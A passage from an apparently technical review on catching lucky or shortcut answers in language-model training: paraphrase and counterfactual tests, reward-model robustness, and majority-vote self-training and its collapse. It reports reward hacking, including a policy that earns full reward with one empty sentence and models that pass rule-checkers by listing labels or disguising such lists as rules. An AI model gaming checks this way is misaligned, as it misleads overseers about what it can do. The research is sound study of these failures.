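Developers can also search for rewordings that a model handles poorly and train on those. Yu, Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on their generated paraphrases improved accuracy on reworded questions. *Exploring Weaknesses in Function Call Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does something similar for models that call software functions. It trains a second model to rewrite users' requests so that the function-calling model fails, and collects the failures as training data. It stops training the rewriter early because a fully trained one tends to repeat the same few patterns.

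In RLVR, adding reworded questions doesn't lower the expected reward for any single guess. A model that guesses blindly succeeds as often on each new version as on the original, and GRPO gives a lucky success as much credit as before. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026), a paper on models that read images and text, points out that GRPO compares rewards only within one version of the input, so it doesn't detect disagreements between versions.

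*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) aims to avoid reinforcing a model that answers multiple-choice questions correctly only when the options are in a favourable order. It pools the rollouts from every ordering of the options and computes each advantage from the pooled mean and standard deviation.

With rewards of 1 and 0, pooling alone doesn't achieve this. Suppose a model is right in seven of eight rollouts under one ordering and one of eight under another. Ordinary GRPO gives each success under the favourable ordering an advantage of +0.38. Pooling raises this to +1.00 because the pooled mean is lower. Pooling does strengthen the penalty for failures under the unfavourable ordering, from −0.38 to −1.00. It also produces an update when the model always succeeds under one ordering and always fails under the other, whereas ordinary GRPO would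 produce none.

#### Rewarding agreement

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewards agreement directly. It trains systems that look up documents before answering, where a small change in wording can bring up different documents. For each question, the method works as follows:

1. A language model writes six paraphrases.
2. The system being trained writes four answers to each, or 24 in total.
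3. Each answer's reward is its average similarity to answers for the other paraphrases, measured by BLEU, a score based on shared words.
4. GRPO compares each reward with those of the other answers to the same paraphrase.

Comparing every answer with every answer to the other paraphrases would take 480 comparisons per question. The researchers reduce this to 72 by sampling, for each answer, three other paraphrases and one answer from each. The system still has to write all 24 answers, three times as many as in a group of eight.

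This reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct. Suppose five paraphrases always produce "Sweden" and the sixth produces "Sweden" twice and "Norway" twice. On the sixth, "Sweden" gets an advantage of +1 and "Norway" gets −1, even if "Norway" is correct. For questions with short answers, the researchers therefore add an accuracy reward with equal weight. If "Norway" is correct, both answers then have a total reward of 1, so the question produces no update. The model is no longer trained toward the wrong answer, but the accuracy reward isn't strong enough to train it toward the correct one.

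In practice, the combination worked well. With Llama-3.1-8B on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, exact-match accuracy rose from 56% to 77%, and agreement across paraphrases, as judged by another model, rose from 77.8% to 91.3%. A test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, separated the two rewards:

| Reward | Exact-match accuracy | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement only | 51.5% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy only | 54.0% | 75.0% |
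| Both | 60.0% | 81.8% |

For questions that need long answers, the researchers used only the agreement reward, with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Judged accuracy rose from 74% to 78% on one benchmark and fell from 61% to 59% on another, while agreement improved on both.

An older experiment shows what can happen without such a restraint. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base to give similar predictions for different wordings of the same fact, usually alongside its ordinary word-prediction training:

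| Training | Accuracy | Consistency | Right on every prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Word prediction only | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
| Word prediction and agreement | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Agreement only | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |

Agreement training alone made the model much more consistent but much less accurate. Even in the successful version, more than half of the gain in the last column came from extra word-prediction training, which did not reward agreement.

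#### Paying only for a full set

The strictest rule would reward a model only if it answered every version of a question correctly, which is also the criterion for ParaRel's strictest score. None of the training methods above uses this rule, so the case for it is based on arithmetic. A blind guesser gets three four-option versions right 1.6% of the time, compared with 25% for one version. Suppose a model reasons validly about all three versions of a question 10% of the time and guesses blindly on all three the rest of the time. Requiring three correct answers instead of one then reduces the share of its rewards that come from lucky guesses from 69% to 12%.

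The benefit shrinks if some answers rely on a shortcut that still works after rewording. If a fifth of the cases without valid reasoning use such a shortcut, the lucky share falls only from 78% to 66%, and almost all the remaining lucky rewards go to answers that use it. A developer who looked only at paraphrase scores would still see a great improvement.

The rule also makes rewards scarce on hard questions. A model with a 30% chance of solving each version, independently, solves all three 2.7% of the time. Only 20% of groups of eight attempts would then contain a success, compared with 94% when each version counts separately. Each attempt would also require three answers instead of one. The rule therefore seems best suited to questions with few possible answers, where guessing is common and the model already has some competence.

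### Paraphrase tests of reward models

A reward model should give a response about the same score after someone rewords it. To test this, *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred response in a pair to neutralise features such as formatting, length and tone while keeping its content. If the reward model then scores it below the rejected response, the preference has flipped. Shortening a padded answer could cause such a flip in the earlier example, where the reward model had learned to favour long answers.

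*reWordBench* (2025) applies many such changes to an existing benchmark and finds that reward models then rank the better response first much less often. Some adversarial changes push accuracy below chance, and natural changes also cause large drops. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores made it more robust to other kinds of change too.

The design of the reward model also matters. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compare two kinds. An explicit reward model computes a score from the language model's internal representation of a response. An implicit one uses the probabilities that the language model assigns to the response's tokens:

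```
implicit reward = β × ln( P(response | prompt) / P_ref(response | prompt) )
```

P_ref is the probability before training and β is a constant. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on the same preferences, starting from the same six language models. Explicit models were usually more accurate when the test responses had been paraphrased or translated, but implicit models did as well or better on the unfamiliar subjects of mathematics and code.

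Their explanation is that training an implicit model raises the probability of particular tokens. This may not raise the score of a response with the same meaning in different words, and can even lower it. An explicit model generalises better if its internal representations of the two responses are similar. Razin and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that implicit models do worse because they must learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. On a task about finding routes through graphs, an implicit model recognised correct routes with 99.3% accuracy but could not produce any.

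#### Passing the test before training

A reward model can pass a paraphrase test and still reward style once a policy trains against it. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) first reworded existing solutions and scored them with two 7-billion-parameter process reward models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score fell by only 0.01 for one model and 0.02 for the other.

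They then trained a small language model with GRPO on the 2024 AIME problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter version of one of these reward models, Skywork, as the only source of reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what the policy had learned, they reworded its solutions to the 2025 problems while keeping the mathematics the same:

| Solutions to the 2025 problems | Average reward |
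| --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, and Tiwari and colleagues attribute that share to style. The share is uncertain because the comparison doesn't include solutions from before training, whose scores might also have fallen when reworded. The earlier test suggests such a fall would be small, though it used the larger version of the reward model and solutions from other sources.

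The other 57% of the gain remained after rewording, but accuracy on the training problems was so low that little of this remainder can reflect sound reasoning. The policy had apparently also learned to write content that the reward model scored highly whether or not it was correct.

Training against the second reward model, from the Qwen family, failed differently. The policy learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no errors, so it earned a reward of 1.0, while accuracy fell to zero. A paraphrase would presumably score just as well.

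## Agreement between outputs as a test

A consistency check compares a model's outputs with one another. It doesn't need a known answer or the carefully checked rewordings that a paraphrase test needs.

### Repeated sampling

The simplest check is to ask the same question several times. Majority voting takes the most common final answer among the responses, and the agreement rate is the share of responses that give it.

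Exact matching would count "1/4" and "0.25" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy avoids this by first grouping answers that mean the same thing. If p(c) is the share of responses in group c, then

```
semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)
```

This is 0 if all the responses agree and 2.3 if ten responses have ten different meanings.

Suppose one model reduces fractions by striking out shared digits, as in the 16/64 example, while another divides properly but often slips. Each answers ten times:

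| Model and question | Ten answers | Agreement | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes digits, 16/64 | 1/4 nine times, one other answer | 90% | 0.33 |
| Divides but slips, 16/64 | 1/4 seven times, three different wrong answers | 70% | 0.94 |
| Strikes digits, 13/39 | 1/9 nine times, one other answer | 90% | 0.33 |

By both measures, the digit-striking model looks more reliable on 16/64 than the model with the valid method. It looks equally reliable on 13/39, where its answer is wrong (13/39 is 1/3). Agreement, like the success rates used to label probes, measures how stable an answer is, not whether the method behind it is valid.

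More samples don't help. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why a vote can be wrong. The sample may miss the answer that the model gives most often, or that answer may itself be wrong. For a question with two possible answers, if each response is right with probability ρ, the chance that a vote among m responses misses the model's favourite is at most

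```
exp(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²)
```

This shrinks quickly as m grows, but the second kind of error doesn't. If each response is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 75% of the time with 11 responses and 98% with 101. If each response is right 40% of the time, the vote is right 25% of the time with 11 responses and 2% with 101.

Researchers can also test stability without repeated sampling. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, add small random changes to a model's internal state just after it finishes reasoning, then check whether its answer changes. They use the results to train a small network that rearranges the model's activations to make false answers easier for a probe to detect. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the method achieved a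 detection score of 86.6%. Their bound on the detector's error includes the error of the best detector based on stability alone, so the guarantee is weak wherever false answers are stable. The method also targets only false answers, so it isn't designed to flag correct answers reached by luck.

### Agreement between methods

Comparing the methods behind the answers is more informative than comparing the answers themselves, and it is easiest when the methods are programs. In *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021) used a dataset in which a program must decide whether a sentence is true of an image of coloured shapes. To separate correct programs from spurious ones, they compared the programs for pairs of sentences that share a phrase, such as "There is a yellow object above a black object" and "There are 2 boxes with a yellow object above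 a black object". If both programs are correct, they should represent the shared phrase in the same way.

Their method works as follows:

1. The parser, the model that writes the programs, shows through its attention weights which words led to each part of a program. A part belongs to the shared phrase if at least 60% of its attention is on that phrase.
2. The method compares the parts for the shared phrase in two programs using the F1 score, which is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if they have nothing in common.
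3. A program's consistency reward is its average F1 score against programs for the other sentence that give the right verdicts, weighted by their probability. The method adds this to the usual reward for a right verdict.

If the program for the second sentence translates the phrase as "yellow", "above" and "black", a program for the first sentence that does the same scores 1. A spurious program that only checks for something black scores 0.5.

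The final parser gave the right verdict on all four of a sentence's images for 74.0% of sentences in the hidden test set, about 10 points more than the best earlier parser. But most of this gain came from another change. In the original programming language, convenient shortcuts meant that even correct programs translated the same phrase in different ways, so Gupta and colleagues redesigned the language. They report the effect of each change on two other sets:

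| Parser | Development set | Public test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original language | 64.8% | 61.3% |
| Redesigned language | 73.6% | 69.6% |
| Redesigned language and consistency reward | 75.9% | 71.0% |

The reward itself added 1.4 to 2.3 points. It also required people to identify equivalent phrases by hand.

#### Voting on how programs behave elsewhere

Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, compare programs by their outputs, so their method doesn't need matching phrases. They collect candidate programs that all give the right verdicts for a sentence and run them on about 80 other images, taken from training examples with similar sentences. A program's score is the share of these images on which it gives the same verdict as the majority of the programs. They discard programs that score below 0.8.

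This is a stricter test than comparing answers to the original question, because all the candidates already give the same answer to that question. Lee and colleagues labelled the programs for 30 sentences by hand. On these sentences, 99.5% of the programs the filter removed were spurious, but it removed only 40% of the spurious programs. Raising the threshold to 1.0 removed 82% of them but produced a worse parser, perhaps because it removed too many useful programs early in training.

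Filtering raised the share of test sentences with four right verdicts from 74.0% to 75.2%. The gain depended on giving more weight to programs containing the operations that the sentence's words suggested. With equal votes the share was 74.1%, and with votes weighted by the parser's probabilities it fell to 72.5%, presumably because the parser already favoured some of the spurious programs. On questions about Wikipedia tables, accuracy was 44.8%, compared with 44.5% for the published base parser. Lee and colleagues also found that the consistency reward from the earlier work no longer helped once they widened the search for programs.

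#### When the majority is spurious

The vote works if spurious programs make different mistakes. Suppose a pool has four correct programs and six spurious ones. If each spurious program is wrong on a different tenth of the images, the correct verdict gets at least nine votes on every image. If all six are wrong on the same tenth, the wrong verdict wins on those images by six votes to four, so the spurious programs score 1.0 and the correct ones score 0.9.

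Lee and colleagues give a real example with the sentence "There are 2 black blocks". The program that looked for exactly two black blocks scored 0.62, so the filter discarded it. A program that looked for at least two scored 1.0, and so did one that only checked whether any object was in a box. "At least two" is an easy mistake to make, and it gives the right verdict on any image with exactly two black blocks.

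Language models usually reason in prose, which researchers can't run on other inputs. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes methods that compare whole reasoning paths as well as final answers, which reportedly makes training more stable. But if ten responses all reduce 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes, their reasoning and answers both agree even though the method is invalid.

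### Logical consistency between questions

Answers to different questions can also constrain each other. If a model gives a 90% probability that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden and a 30% probability that she wasn't, the total is 120% instead of 100%. At least one must be wrong by 10 points or more, which we can tell without knowing where she was born. Similarly, "A and B" can't be more probable than A, and an event can't be more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2040. Such checks are attractive when people can't grade the answers, as with long-range forecasts or problems beyond any expert.

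Comparing answers to related questions can catch some luck that repeated sampling misses. The small model that answered "YES" to all 1,200 logic questions would look perfectly consistent under repeated sampling. If it also answered "YES" when asked whether each conclusion failed to follow, the contradiction would show that its right answers were no evidence of reasoning.

But a shortcut can produce coherent outputs. A model that uses the name rule might give a 95% chance that Lindgren was born in Sweden and a 5% chance that she was born elsewhere. It would give the same probabilities for Charles Lindbergh, which also add up to 100%. Asking for the city might not expose the rule either. The model might guess Stockholm for Lindgren, which is wrong (she was born in Vimmerby) but consistent with Sweden.

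A contradiction also doesn't show which answer is wrong, so we can't use it to decide whether to withdraw credit from a particular answer. A model can pass the negation test without knowing anything by giving every statement and its opposite a 50% probability. Failing a logical check proves that a model has made an error, but passing one is weak evidence of competence unless a model using a likely shortcut would answer the questions inconsistently.

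### Agreement as a reward

Measuring agreement doesn't require a known answer, so developers can use it to train models on unlabelled questions. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples 64 responses to each question, treats the majority answer as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to responses that match it and 0 to the rest. GRPO then updates the model as usual.

The gains can be large. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each benchmark's questions without showing it the answers. Its accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA-Diamond. On another mathematics benchmark, a smaller model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points above its majority-vote accuracy before training, so the model did more than learn to reproduce its original votes.

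Some of the gain may come from memory. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the same Qwen model, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. If the model also remembers answers, a vote could reward it for recalling them.

#### Right rewards from wrong labels

Early in training on the AIME questions, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The model's wrong answers varied so much that even when the majority answer was wrong, most of them differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0.

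The 92% figure makes the reward look better than it is. Suppose ten responses include the right answer once, one wrong answer twice, and seven other wrong answers once each. The majority vote picks the repeated wrong answer, yet seven of the ten rewards are correct. GRPO gives the two responses with the majority answer an advantage of +2.0 and gives the response with the right answer −0.5. At 37% label accuracy, the majority is wrong on 63% of the questions, and on those questions all the positive credit goes to wrong answers.

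Surprisingly, training still helps. One reason is that the labels improve as the model does. Another may be that much of the early gain doesn't depend on the labels. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong still became more accurate on other mathematics problems. The paper cites earlier work that attributes early gains to learning the expected output format.

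#### Why confidence grows

He and colleagues also show what voting does to a single question. If p is the probability of the majority answer and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour, the best policy for that reward gives the answer a new probability of

```
p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)
```

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, then 73%, then 84%. Actual updates move only part of the way to these values, but as long as the same answer keeps winning the vote, its probability approaches 100% whether or not it is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result.

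A related experiment by He and colleagues rewarded confidence directly instead of counting votes. They trained a model separately on each of 25 problems. Training changed whether the model's top answer was right on only three problems. On the other 22, it just made the model more confident in its initial preference.

#### The collapse

Over a whole training set, accuracy usually rises and then falls. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found that rewarding the majority answer at first worked about as well as rewarding the correct one. On DAPO, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, while the reward jumped. After this drop, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost any question, which earns the maximum reward because all the responses agree.

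The collapse can be hard to notice from the reasoning. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes models that learned to put a wrong but consistent answer in the final-answer box, while their reasoning stayed largely intact. Their mathematics scores fell, but scores on programming and general knowledge, where the grader doesn't read that box, hardly changed.

Even with carefully tuned settings, the model that He and colleagues trained on DAPO collapsed after about 1,000 updates. The size of the training set mattered more than the settings. Over 600 updates, training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more led the model to exploit the reward. The researchers think a small set changes the model only locally, which would explain why training on a small benchmark can work when training on a large collection fails.

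The model's starting ability matters too. Wang and colleagues tested majority rewards on five small models. On the 2025 AIME, training collapsed for the two models that started at 0.8% and 0.3% accuracy, whose majority answers were presumably almost always wrong. Their own method, which updates more cautiously when the vote is split, matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. It collapsed in the same two cases, as we would expect, since it can't correct a confident wrong majority.

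*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines training with three kinds of weak reward, based on majority votes, scarce labels or noisy labels. It links success to how well a model's reasoning supports its answers before training. Models that failed often reached right answers through steps that didn't justify them. More varied outputs didn't help by themselves. For one Llama model that had failed, additional mathematical pretraining and practice on explicit reasoning traces made all three kinds of reward work.

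#### Adding an outside check

The simplest protection is to stop training early, using a few questions with known answers to detect when accuracy peaks. But average accuracy can hide losses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models in which majority training lost 21.6% of problems and gained 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed the same or rose.

Other methods correct the vote with evidence from outside the model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that wrong majorities become much more common on harder questions and uses tools to check responses and adjust their votes. *TRUER* (2026) trains a separate model on labelled problems to correct the rewards, because a model's judgement of its own answers may share the errors that produced them.

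The outside check can be partial. In studies that Gupta and Joshi review, labeling 20% of problems prevented collapse if the developers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random. Another method rewarded the majority answer only if a computer could check a proof of it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on true answers. These checks address wrong majority answers, but they would still reward the digit-striking model for 16/64, because its majority answer is correct.

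## Counterfactual inputs as a test

A counterfactual input is an input altered so that the intended method and a shortcut give different results. For a model that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes, 16/96 is such an input, because the same shortcut gives 1/9 when the right answer is 1/6. Rewording the question about 16/64 can't expose the shortcut, because it gives the right answer for that fraction regardless of the wording.

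*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that a model recalling a memorised answer will tend to repeat it after a small change in the question's meaning, but may fail to recall it when the question is reworded. A model that reasons should change its answer when the meaning changes and keep it when only the wording does.

The test takes four steps:

1. Name the suspected shortcut, such as striking out shared digits.
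2. Alter the input so that the shortcut gives a wrong answer, for example by replacing 16/64 with 16/96.
3. Confirm the new correct answer, here 1/6.
4. Count a success only if the model gets every input in the set right, including the original.

Counterfactual inputs can be much more informative than paraphrases. In the earlier example with guesses and a shortcut that survived rewording, passing two wordings raised the probability of competence to only 80%. If the second input is instead one on which the shortcut fails, passing both raises it to 95%. But if the model uses a shortcut that the tester didn't think of, the altered input may be no better than another paraphrase.

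### One sentence, four images

Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017) built this test into a reward in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*. Their dataset, which the later work on comparing programs also used, pairs each sentence about coloured shapes with four images. A spurious program is right about half the time on a single image because there are only two possible verdicts. They therefore rewarded a program only if it was right on all four images, which they calculate lowers the chance of a random success from 1/2 to 1/16.

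That figure assumes that a spurious program is right half the time and that its successes on the four images are independent. Many spurious programs are right more often. For example, a program that translates "exactly two black blocks" as "at least two" is wrong only on images with three or more. If one image in ten has that many, the program passes all four images 66% of the time. If the four images also resemble one another, passing all four is little more evidence that a program is correct than passing one.

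The strict reward still improved accuracy greatly. On the development set, the full system gave the right verdict 85.7% of the time, and was right on all four images for 67.4% of sentences. When Goldman and colleagues rewarded each image separately, these figures fell to 58.2% and 11.2%. Always answering "true" would score 55.3%. A parser with a 58.2% chance of being right on each image, independently of the others, would get all four right for 11.5% of sentences, so the successes of the parser trained with separate rewards look like luck. The same calculation for the full system gives 54%, well below the actual 67.4%, which suggests that its right verdicts were concentrated on sentences it had translated correctly.

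But the strict reward didn't work by itself. A parser trained from scratch with it reached only 53.2% and 7.1%, presumably because it rarely found a program that passed. The full system first learned from about 5,600 pairs of sentences and programs, which the researchers generated from 106 hand-annotated patterns. It also reused programs that had received rewards on similar sentences. Extended test suites for code use the same principle as the four images, adding inputs on which a wrong program is likely to fail.

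### Renaming the objects

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on finding logical rules. A model reads descriptions of several trains and their cars, with each train labeled eastbound or westbound, and must write a rule that explains the labels. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The first answer below means that a train goes east if it has a red car. The second just repeats a label.

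```
rule:       eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
shortcut:   eastbound(train0).
```

A checker that only compares labels accepts both answers. Strictly speaking, the second is a verifier false positive, because the task requires a rule and the answer only lists labels. Those labels are all correct, so checking them more carefully on the same trains wouldn't catch this.

Isomorphic perturbation testing checks the same answer against a second version of the task, in which every train and car has a new name and everything else stays the same. If train0 becomes t1, its car is still red, so a rule about red cars still works. A list of train names fails because the new version has no train0. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one. The model doesn't have to answer again, so random variation between answers can't affect the result.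 Unlike interventions on internal states, the test doesn't need access to the model's activations.

The table shows how often models took the shortcut on 250 tasks at each level of difficulty. The last column, calculated from the reported accuracies, gives the share of accepted hard-task answers that came from the shortcut.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Shortcuts among accepted hard answers |
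| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0% | 0% | 5.6% | 7.2% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0% | 0.4% | 9.2% | 23.6% | 35% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0% | 14.8% | 58.8% | 73.6% | 96% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 58% |

Shortcuts, like lucky answers in general, contaminate results most where models are least competent. On hard tasks, GPT-5 found a valid rule 50% of the time and almost never took the shortcut, while GPT-5 nano found a valid rule 3% of the time and took the shortcut of listing labels on most of the rest. More reasoning effort increased both valid rules and shortcuts. Between low and high effort, GPT-5 mini's valid rules on hard tasks rose from 8% to 44%, and its shortcuts rose from zero to 23.6%.

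Some shortcuts looked like rules. In one case, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has car0_1 or any of several other named cars, which is another way of listing the trains. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal the shortcut. The instruction to write a rule may also explain the answer's form. A checker that rejected only plain lists would miss these answers, but renaming catches them.

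Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with RLVR, because the GPT-4 models, the chat version of GPT-5 and three Ministral models never used it. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers could only presume how OpenAI had trained its models, and two Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR never used the shortcut either. A better comparison is between Olmo 3 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B. Olmo 3.1 32B had the same kind of RLVR training for longer, and it used the shortcut 13 times.

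The best evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which the researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 updates, one with the ordinary checker and one with the renamed check. With the ordinary checker, the scores on both checks rose together until about update 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart, where the maximum reward was 10. With the renamed check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. The runs differed only in the checker, so ordinary checking caused the shortcut here, though this is a single pair of runs on one kind of task.

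*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a wider dispute about such results. One view is that RLVR tolerates checker errors, and any exploitation of them comes from the base model. The other is that RLVR amplifies the exploitation, and the paper counts the train experiment as evidence for this view. The two views are partly compatible, because RLVR can only reward label lists if the model already writes them sometimes.

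Renaming also catches only shortcuts that depend on names. A model could describe each eastbound train by its full set of features ("one red car and two short blue ones") and join these descriptions with "or". That answer would still be correct after renaming, although it is no more a general rule than the list is. Exposing it would require testing the model on new trains labelled by the true rule.

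### Altered problems as evaluations

When the answer isn't a program, the model must answer again for each altered input, and often someone has to write the alterations. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) introduced a standard form of this test. A contrast set consists of inputs close to an original example, each with its own correct label, and a model is consistent only if it labels all of them correctly.

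*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) automated the process for grade-school mathematics. According to *LPDS* (2026), it consists of 100 templates made from existing problems, with names, numbers and other details as parameters. Changing these details lowered models' accuracy significantly, according to *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026). Only changing the numbers makes a remembered answer wrong, since a problem about apples has the same answer whatever their owner is called.

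This test has become much easier to pass. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost only 1.3 points on 1,000 altered problems when it reasoned in ordinary language, and the alterations broke 1.8% of the problems. That suggests the model remembered few of its right answers to the originals. It may also mean that models have practiced on similar templates.

#### Replacing a rule

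Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, made a more drastic change by having a language model replace a mathematical rule in each problem with a contrary one. They accepted only answers that followed the new rule. For example, the usual way to count the divisors of 12 is to write it as 2² × 3¹, add 1 to each exponent and multiply the results, which gives 3 × 2 = 6. Under the altered rule, the results are added instead, so the answer is 5. The model they tested still answered 6.

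Accuracy fell on the altered problems, from 74.8% to 41.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO and from 64.2% to 36.0% for a 3-billion-parameter one. Three PhD students checked 50 of these problems and judged 93% to be unambiguous and 95% to be solvable. So at most 12% were ambiguous or unsolvable, too few to explain a 34-point drop.

Chen and colleagues interpret the drop as recitation instead of reasoning. Their examples fit this interpretation, but they don't report how many wrong answers followed the old rule. They also don't report how the models did on the altered problems before training, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the failures. One of their examples is also debatable. The altered rule puts subtraction before multiplication, and the problem requires evaluating 3x − 2 at x = 0. They expect 3 × (0 − 2) = −6, but someone who reads "3x"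 as a single quantity would get −2 while still following the rule.

#### Riddles without the trick

Some of the best evidence from 2026 comes from riddles. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. He can do this because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday.

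Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered versions, which removed the trick. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, they gave a trick explanation where a literal one was enough. To test for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue. Models that had memorised a riddle were more likely to solve the original but less likely to solve the altered version, which is what we would expect if they were using recall as a shortcut.

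None of the models used extended reasoning, which might have helped them notice the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and usually switched to a literal answer.

Results on other tasks vary too. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tests how well models predict a program's output after a change to its input. Most models did slightly worse than on the original inputs, Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better, and GPT-5.2 did much worse.

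Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and found that models often repeated the memorised solution. They also classified the individual reasoning steps of five smaller open models. In less than 6% of these steps, a flawed premise happened to lead to a correct conclusion. This is a rough estimate because another model assigned the labels, and its labels matched those of human annotators 71% of the time.

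### Why a drop need not show luck

A competent model can also fail an altered problem, because the new version may be harder, ambiguous or unnatural. Take the same mixture as before (50% competence, 40% guesses and 10% shortcuts), and suppose that a competent model fails the altered version 30% of the time. Competence would then account for 46% of the answers that were right on the original and wrong on the altered version, so a tester who called all of these answers lucky would be wrong almost half the time.

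#### Difficulty

One control is to give both versions to people. In the riddle study, 100 adults got 50.5% of the originals right and 80.5% of the altered versions. The altered riddles are therefore easier for people, so the questions themselves are unlikely to explain why models struggle with them. An expert can also keep the difficulty roughly constant. For *GTBench* (2026), a graph theorist altered nine problems, keeping the concept and level the same, and worked out the new answers.

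Even with difficulty controlled, a drop in score may have a cause other than recall. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the people, places, dates and numbers in the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles with invented ones. They wrote rules to keep each document coherent, for example by requiring casualties to add up to the stated total. On reasoning questions whose answers changed, all nine models did worse, by 6.5 to 8.1 points. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers on the invented versions matched the original answer, so the drop does not show that they had been recalling answers about the real subjects. They may instead have found the texts harder to follow without familiar names.

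Tighidet and colleagues also included questions whose answers stayed the same after the replacement, so that a remembered answer would still be right. Only three of the nine models did significantly worse on these. Such questions would be a good control in other tests too. With fractions, a tester could replace 16/64 with 16/96, where striking out the shared digit gives the wrong answer, and separately with 19/95, where it still works. A model that just finds unfamiliar fractions hard should struggle with both, while a model that strikes out digits should fail only on 16/96.

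Alterations are also more useful when the shortcut predicts a particular wrong answer. An answer of 1/9 for 16/96 suggests digit-striking, but 1/7 doesn't. *GroundBench* (2026) applies this idea to images of objects with several usable parts. It keeps the image but asks about a part other than the usual one, so a model that ignores the request and gives the usual action makes a recognisable error.

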